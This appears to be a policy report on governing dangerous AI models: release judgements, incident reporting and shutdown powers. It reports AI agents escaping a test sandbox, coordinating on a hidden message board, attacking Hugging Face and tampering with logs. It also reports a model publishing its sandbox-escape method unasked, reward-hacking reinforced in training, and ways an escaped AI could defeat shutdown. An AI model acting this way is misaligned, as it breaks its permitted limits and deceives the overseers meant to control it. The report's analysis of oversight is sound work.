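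The findings about how people use rules carry over to AI better, since they depend less on the subject. People allowed to depart from a rule tend to do so too often, and an executive with a launch date has a stronger motive than a psychologist to find an exception. This is another reason to set rules before a launch is at stake. Staff may also fail to apply a rule, as happened in MERIT and at Anthropic, which went 11 months without filters on contractors' conversations. The sepsis trials suggest checking from time to time whether a rule still improves on what people would do without it.

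### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied largely on judgement when it decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. One early warning came from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whom the company pays to attack its models. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reports that Carlini tried the model in February and was staggered by what it could do.

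Anthropic's standard tests were no longer much help. The model solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic used from one public set of hacking challenges, on each of 10 attempts, so those exercises could no longer measure its improvement. Results on real software were more informative. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

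Outside testers also found limits. The model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). The simulated company network it did break into had no active defences.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity, and had time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic made this decision itself, though it was also discussing the model with US officials. Its Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes its published risk assessment, in which the company still rated catastrophic risks as low.

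Anthropic's own rules would have allowed a general release of the model. The company states that its decision against one "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under OpenAI's framework, the model would almost certainly have counted as High, which requires safeguards before release. It might also have counted as Critical, since it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major systems by itself. Its failure against the up-to-date sandbox leaves this in doubt, so someone would have had to judge whether the rule applied. The network-attack test that Anterola and colleagues propose would also have required safeguards, but they designed it after seeing the model's results.

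Some people saw the decision as a failure of Anthropic's framework. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought this too pessimistic, because the company may have restricted the model over a specific threat that was not among the framework's main concerns. This is a fair defence of the decision, but it supports the framework less well, because a less careful company could have followed the same document and released the model.

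The decision also invited suspicion, because calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity. OpenAI had said much the same about its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and many in the industry dismissed the claim. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that this time thousands of software flaws provided real evidence. The independent developer Simon Willison also found the risks credible, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* he called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that keeping such models from general release until June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He was defending his own record, but a company that only wanted publicity would have had good reason to end the restriction sooner.

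Other criticisms concern how Anthropic carried out the decision. Its policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. It did so on 7 April, but *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that this was too late, because launch partners already had access. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of them had been using the model for several weeks. The limits on access may have failed too. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

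Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that access was being extended to about 150 more organisations. This is good evidence that defenders used the time, although the flaws they found were not necessarily fixed. The time was also limited. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

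The company was less clear about what would end the restriction. In April it said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, but it didn't specify how well they had to work. It released Fable 5 with such safeguards on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, but says someone apparently got round the new safeguards soon after the release. The US directive of June followed. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for the safeguards, so they had no common way to settle whether a jailbreak meant the safeguards had failed.

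Anthropic's judgement was weakest when it decided on internal deployment. It held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, and the model passed. Staff and testers later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a tester asked the model to escape from a sandbox, and the model also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated tests could not reproduce the long working sessions in which the problems arose, so even a careful reviewer relying on those tests could easily have missed them.

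### Making judgement easier to check

Written reasons make a judgement easier to challenge, especially if the decision-makers finish them before they know the outcome. Anthropic's system card provides some of this reasoning. It describes its claim that the model could not replace senior researchers as one officer's qualitative judgement, so it includes examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that a single test then settled. Readers can dispute whether such examples are typical. Decision-makers should also state what evidence would change their decision. Anthropic's April announcement was vague about this.

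Independent reviewers can check reasons that a company cannot publish. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually fast progress to human research rather than AI, based mainly on interviews with its own staff. It called this evidence its most direct but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, so it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also planned to ask reviewers of a related risk report whether its redactions were appropriate. This helps, but trial monitoring boards are in a stronger position because they see the results before the sponsor does and make a recommendation before the decision is made.

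A group decision can hide how uncertain its members were. If four people put the chance of serious harm at 1% and a fifth puts it at 16%, the average is the same as if all five had said 4%, but the fifth person may be wrong or may know something the others do not. Each member should therefore write down an estimate before the discussion, and the record should include the reasons of anyone who disagrees with the outcome. The US Federal Reserve names the members who vote against its interest-rate decisions, and markets and the public have got used to it. A company may worry that a written objection will end up in court, which is a real drawback but also gives executives a reason to take the objection seriously.

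A judgement also needs a deadline, because otherwise a group can let a danger continue by asking for more evidence. But a deadline can be too short, as the 24-hour review suggests, so it should depend on how soon harm could occur and how long a useful test takes. If a failure tends to appear only after a week of use, a one-day review cannot rule it out, and the reviewers should either allow a small trial or treat the question as open.

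The group must also set a default in case it reaches no decision in time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts has a deadline and a default, which is to pause the activity. As with the burden of proof, the default should be to wait if a release would be irreversible, and can be to go ahead if people could detect and repair the harm. Whoever benefits from the default has little reason to hurry, so the group should choose the default before anyone knows whom it will benefit.

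### Rules that start a review

A rule can require people to meet, look at specified evidence and make a decision by a certain date, while leaving the outcome to them. Stopping boundaries in clinical trials work roughly this way. The testing law that Amodei proposes would work the same way, since models above a compute threshold would have to be tested and officials would then decide whether to block them.

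The rule that starts the review can be crude, like START, because people check the result. It can also include an open category, like the one for worried staff in MERIT. For example, a developer could hold a review whenever a model crosses a capability threshold or two members of the safety team ask for one in writing.

Letting reviewers cancel an alarm is riskier, as an example with invented numbers shows. The earlier test flagged 585 of 10,000 models, and 90 of the flagged models were dangerous. As before, each delay costs $2 billion and each dangerous model released costs $100 billion. Suppose reviewers check every flagged model and correctly clear 80% of the safe ones.

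| Dangerous models that reviewers wrongly clear | Cost of delays | Loss from dangerous models released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, delay them all | $1,170 billion | $0 | $1,170 billion |
| 5% | $369 billion | $450 billion | $819 billion |
| 10% | $360 billion | $900 billion | $1,260 billion |

The review is worthwhile only if reviewers wrongly clear fewer than about 9% of the dangerous models. Even reviewers who catch 90% of them would do more harm than good. If missing a danger did less harm, or a delay did more, reviewers could make more mistakes and still be useful.

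Nobody knows how often real reviewers would wrongly clear a dangerous model. Until someone does, it makes sense, at least for catastrophic harms, to let people add a restriction on fairly weak grounds but require strong grounds to lift one that a rule has imposed. For instance, a company could require two independent reviewers to agree before a restriction is lifted, and publish their reasons. This approach will produce more false alarms. Reviewers should be able to overrule the rule more easily when a restriction itself endangers people, such as by taking a security tool away from a hospital under attack.

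Developers could also start collecting the kind of record medicine already has, which compares expert judgement with simple formulas. Before each release, reviewers could write down the probability that, for example, outsiders will get round a particular safeguard within 30 days. After 50 such forecasts, developers could compare their accuracy with that of a simple formula based on test results. This would show whose judgement about ordinary failures is reliable and how often overruling the formula was a mistake, but it would not prove that anyone can predict a catastrophe.

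## Acting on an incident or a near miss

The first strong evidence of a danger sometimes comes from an incident or a near miss, which is an event that caused little harm but could have caused much more. The best-documented near miss in AI is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using isolated machines and leaving off some of the safeguards it puts on its products. The agents taking the test were mostly copies of a research model that the company never planned to release. According to OpenAI, they found a way onto the internet, searched for the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face to look for them there.

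OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries on a hidden message board. METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The known harm was small. The agents took limited private data and some login credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also got into four accounts on other services, as OpenAI reported in an update to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident* (2026). OpenAI's customers lost no data. The attack did not help the agents, most of which already had the right answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers.

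| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal system. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the message board, and resumes testing |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having contained it |
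| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the company connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Each company had only part of the information. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the evidence in its own systems, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May.

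OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. Outsiders know less about why the early warnings didn't lead to action. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

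### From a near miss to a catastrophe

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns against dismissing the attack because it did little damage. He argues that a more capable group of agents with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so his range starts in March 2027.

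Amodei's argument assumes that the agents' tendencies stay the same while their capabilities grow. The attack is good evidence about those tendencies, because nobody told the agents to attack a real company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

The 700 attacking agents influenced one another, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

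The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their circumstances. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test. A more capable model might therefore behave much better, but it could also behave worse. Complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and the training reinforced them.

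The attack is much weaker evidence of how much damage future agents could do. These agents broke into one company and a few accounts elsewhere before Hugging Face stopped them, and they often got in each other's way. To take over the internet, agents would have to break into a huge number of networks with different defences and stay there while people tried to remove them. Amodei does not explain how he arrived at his estimate of 6 to 12 months, and he gives no probability. Models have been improving quickly at simulated network attacks, but defenders can use better models too.

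The formula for the action threshold helps show which part of the argument a near miss supports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar group has a 20% chance of getting loose in the next year. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it can do $300 billion of damage, and then a 25% chance that nobody contains it in time. Multiplying the three gives a 1% chance of catastrophe. A precaution that costs $1 billion and averts half the loss is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/(0.5 × 300), or about 0.67%, so the developer should take it.

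If the chance that the group is capable enough were 5% instead of 20%, the overall chance would be 0.25%, and the same precaution would not be worthwhile. A near miss is a strong reason to raise the first of these probabilities. To estimate the other two, developers need to test what their models can do against active defenders.

### What companies must report

Other developers and governments can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. The table compares three laws that require companies to report incidents involving general-purpose models.

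| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for other serious harm | Usually |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
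| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes, with the same exception |

The EU deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, as described by BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and The Next Web. The Act itself only requires providers of these models to report "without undue delay". The code also requires companies to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

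The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists these four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

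The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) gives the same definition. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours under the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this was because the attack had caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because it began in a safety evaluation.

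The evaluation is the weaker reason, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. But the state would still have had to show that this deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe exceeding SB 53's limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

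Legislators in both states had considered broader rules. In California, an amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the state legislature. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version's examples included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but New York adopted California's narrower definition in the final text.

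The EU rules have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a provider's reporting duties begin when it puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. OpenAI did report a separate incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered this.

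A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, but a broader definition might have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report agents that reached the internet without permission, its report would have been due by mid-June, 15 days after it first saw this activity in late May and more than three weeks before the break-in. Officials might have overlooked the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to work out what the activity meant.

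The main argument against reporting near misses is that officials could receive so many minor reports that they miss an important one. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Companies may also fear bad publicity, although SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI proposed a narrower extension of SB 53. The law would also apply to models in training or evaluation, and would cover behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal should produce few trivial reports. It would have covered the break-in, but perhaps not the warning signs in May, when OpenAI had seen agents get online but not attack anyone.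 *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Eight criteria for escalation

Once someone has reported an incident, officials have to decide whether it needs escalation to a body with more authority or wider reach. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether it needs an international response. An assessor asks these questions in order:

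1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? If so, the assessor escalates at once, without waiting for confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
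5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An assessor escalates an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if it is severe and spreading across borders. Some less serious incidents, such as near misses that reveal a wider weakness, lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest.

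Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to help spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used Grok to make sexual images of others without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
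| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
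| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the spying campaign. The test cannot measure how often the criteria give the wrong answer, because the researchers chose and classified the incidents themselves and had no independent set of correct answers.

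Some results also depended on judgement. The Grok images and the chatbot users' distress reached only level 3 for any single kind of harm, but the researchers escalated both because they considered the combined harm severe. They issued only an alert for the coding agent, although they listed it as a loss of control, which the third criterion would escalate at once. Assessors would need a clearer definition of when a developer has lost control.

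Gomez and colleagues found four faults in existing reporting rules, including those of the EU and California:

- Many rules require confirmed harm even when it would come too late to act on. A developer may discover that its model helped someone with a weapon but never find out what that person did next.
- Rules usually assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but millions together could reach level 4 or 5.
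- Some definitions are impractical to apply. A developer cannot quickly tell whether an incident has violated EU law on fundamental rights. California's figures are easier to check, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall far below them.
- Rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, so they tend to miss standing harms.

The EU's rules for financial companies avoid two of these faults. Companies must combine computer failures with the same cause, and the thresholds are moderate and easy to check, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

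But better thresholds are not enough if nobody has the information to apply them. AI developers usually see the first signs of a danger but have the least reason to report it. Other incidents leave no trace in a developer's systems. For example, it took intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors to uncover the Russian fake-news campaign.

### Applying the criteria to OpenAI's agents

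The next table applies Gomez and colleagues' criteria to the Hugging Face attack, a case they did not test. It uses what OpenAI and others had made public by September 2026. Other assessors might answer some of the questions differently.

| Criterion | Answer for the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes |
| 2. Excluded by existing rules | Not as a military use, though an exemption for unreleased models could end the assessment here |
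| 3. Immediate escalation | Yes, because the agents left the test and attacked a company without instructions to do so |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents |
| 5. Severe harm | Probably not, judging by the limited data taken and the small economic damage |
| 6. International coordination needed | Probably not, because Hugging Face contained the attack itself |
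| 7. Permanent damage affecting other countries | None known |
| 8. Near miss | Yes, because other developers run similar tests |

The attack qualifies for escalation only because of the third criterion. Without that criterion, it would have led to an alert as a near miss.

The answer also depends on who is assessing the incident and when. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whether a criminal had sent the agent or a developer had lost control of it. It therefore had grounds for an alert but not for escalation under the third criterion. In late May, OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet without permission. On a literal reading, that was already a loss of control that called for an international response. Such a response seems excessive given what the company had seen. An urgent internal review would have been more proportionate and might have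 been enough to prevent the attack.

### How countries report outbreaks

The idea of escalating some events immediately comes from the International Health Regulations, under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype.

For other events, officials ask four questions:

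1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment.

A similar test would have worked well for the Hugging Face attack. The damage was not serious, but the attack was highly unusual, and other developers' agents could do something similar. Those two yes answers would have been enough for a report, without anyone having to decide whether the attack was a catastrophe.

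Once the WHO has been notified of an event, its director-general decides separately whether to declare an emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. To qualify, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

These conditions have not produced consistent decisions. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and found that committees often interpreted the conditions vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee advised three times against declaring an emergency, including after cases had reached Uganda, before recommending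 one in July 2019. In 2022 most committee members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, but the director-general declared one.

Experts will inevitably be somewhat inconsistent when they judge unfamiliar events such as a new disease outbreak, but this is much less dangerous if other countries already know about the outbreak. AI rules could likewise set a much lower threshold for notifying a government than for halting a model, since an unnecessary notification takes only a few hours of officials' time.

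AI has no good equivalent of the always-notify list yet. No test can confirm that a developer has lost control of a model in the way a laboratory can confirm smallpox, so an AI list would have to name observable events, such as an agent getting into another organisation's systems without permission. The incentives to hide events are more alike, since a company may hide an incident for fear of losing customers, much as a country may hide an outbreak for fear of losing trade.

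### When harm never stops

The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week, but an ongoing harm may have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. This became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure measures how much harm AI caused, since many of the people in distress might have been unwell anyway.

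Gomez and colleagues propose that officials act when the rate, severity or distribution of such harm changes abnormally. The harm's existence alone is too low a threshold because officials would be escalating constantly, and a single severe event might never come. Financial companies already do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

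Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 users each week and normally finds 70 in distress. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about 8, the square root of 70. If the trigger is a count above 95, which exceeds the normal count by about three times that amount, it will go off by chance about once in ten years. If a new version of the model raises the rate from 0.07% to 0.1%, the expected count rises to 100, and the trigger will probably go off within two weeks. The developer can then compare users of the old and new versions, and withdraw the new one if it caused the increase.

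The baseline needs just as much care. If the rate rises by 1% a week and the developer compares each week only with the one before, it will never notice anything unusual, even though the rate will be 68% higher after a year. With a fixed baseline of 70, the expected count passes 95 after about 31 weeks.

A trigger based on change also does not go off when the rate is steady but already much too high. If the number of users doubles while the rate stays the same, twice as many people are in distress, but the trigger still does not go off. A developer therefore also needs a limit on the total number of people harmed.

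Gomez and colleagues say companies must first agree on what to measure, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures describe different things. Companies would then need to measure it continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, before anyone could set a sensible tolerance. Until then, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline.

An average can also hide harm to a vulnerable group. If teenagers made up 5% of the sample and had the same rate of distress as everyone else, doubling their rate would raise the weekly count only from 70 to 73.5, which looks like chance. The developer would need to track teenagers separately to notice the increase. Some developers already use software that estimates users' ages.

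## Choosing, authorising and ending the intervention

Once a danger justifies acting, a decision-maker can usually choose from several responses. A sensible starting rule is to take narrow, reversible steps when the evidence is weak and keep broad or lasting ones for when it is strong.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The formula for the action threshold, C/(eL), explains why the rule usually works. The table uses invented numbers for a model that might cause $100 billion of damage.

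| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Better than doing nothing if the probability is above | Best of the three if the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week hold for more tests | $0.1 billion | 10% | 1% | 1% to 2.25% |
| Access for vetted customers only | $1 billion | 50% | 2% | 2.25% to 10% |
| Withdrawal | $5 billion | 90% | 5.6% | Above 10% |

The last two columns differ because a heavy step has to be better than the next lighter one, not just better than doing nothing. Withdrawal costs $4 billion more than restricting access and averts another 40% of the loss, so the extra cost is worthwhile only if the probability is above 4/(0.4 × 100), or 10%. At 7%, withdrawal is better than doing nothing, but restricting access is better still.

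The rule fails when only a large step would work. Suppose the danger is that the model will copy itself to outside servers, and neither of the lighter steps makes this less likely. Withdrawal then only has to be better than doing nothing, and the probability needed to justify it falls from 10% to 5.6%. If the probability is 7%, someone who followed the rule would restrict access and lose $1 billion without reducing the danger. Weak evidence of danger can therefore justify a drastic step. But anyone who wants a drastic step can claim that nothing smaller would work, so that claim needs its own evidence.

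Trying the steps in order can also take too long. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from monitoring to cutting off a data centre's electricity. The lower steps can all fail together, because an agent may hold passwords nobody knows about, feed its operators false logs, or already be running on computers its developer doesn't control.

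### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced this choice after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for responding, including switching off the motor that MCAS used to move part of the tail.

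On 3 December the FAA finished a formal risk estimate, which predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a US House of Representatives committee. The agency kept relying on the pilot instruction while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March after satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

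The estimate of fifteen crashes covered decades in which thousands of the planes would be flying. If the fleet flew 100,000 aircraft-years in all (an invented round figure), that would mean one crash in about 6,700 aircraft-years. For the roughly 350 planes in service, the chance of a crash during an eight-month wait for new software would be about 3.5%. An official could have thought this tolerable without grounding the planes, especially with the instruction reducing the risk further.

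However, the planes had probably flown fewer than 300 aircraft-years before the first crash. If the estimate was right, the chance of a crash that early was less than 5%. That was a good reason to suspect the real risk was much higher.

The FAA also relied on the instruction without good evidence of how much it would reduce the risk. In Ethiopia, the preliminary report found that the crew did switch off the motor but could not then move the tail by hand. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, found in September 2019 that Boeing's safety assessments had not considered how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. The instruction was cheap and easy to reverse, which justified trying it on weak evidence but did not show that it would work. An AI developer that responds to an alarm by adding a filter should likewise test the filter before relying on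 it in place of a halt.

The regulators who grounded the plane first had no better data than the FAA, but they required proof that the plane was safe to fly, whereas the FAA required proof that it should be grounded.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

One objection to acting early is that people may ignore the next warning if the last one was false. Research on storm warnings gives this some support.

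In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied evacuation on South Carolina's coast after two 1996 hurricanes came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated before the second storm. A single false alarm may do little harm if people can see why officials were worried.

Frequent mistakes seem to matter more. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-warning rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not match the real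 one, so it is unclear how the effect arises.

Explaining the uncertainty in a warning may help people respond to it. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. They followed advice less when it had produced more false alarms, though a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. When they were also given the probability of frost, they followed the advice more and made better decisions.

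Unnecessary interventions are only loosely comparable to false alarms from a siren, because a developer can't ignore a legal order the way a family can ignore a siren. They are more likely to make developers share less information, or to make legislators take away the authority's power to intervene. An authority that estimates a 5% chance of serious harm can be right to act even if no harm would have followed, and people are more likely to understand that if they heard the estimate beforehand.

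### What the law allows now

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The main gap in this power is models that a company uses only for its own research.

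American states have much weaker powers. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer but not shut down its model. In September the state also adopted a law on independent bodies that assess AI systems and another creating a register of AI auditors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over attacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but it is usually too slow for an emergency.

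The federal government has no law designed to stop a dangerous model. In June it used export controls instead, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

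Officials might also struggle to stop a system physically. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even then, backup power could keep data centres running, as it did for some in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

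Company boards can act fastest because they can stop a release or a training run without having to prove their case to anyone else. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a launch. But directors also answer to investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits but doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

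### The proposals of late 2026

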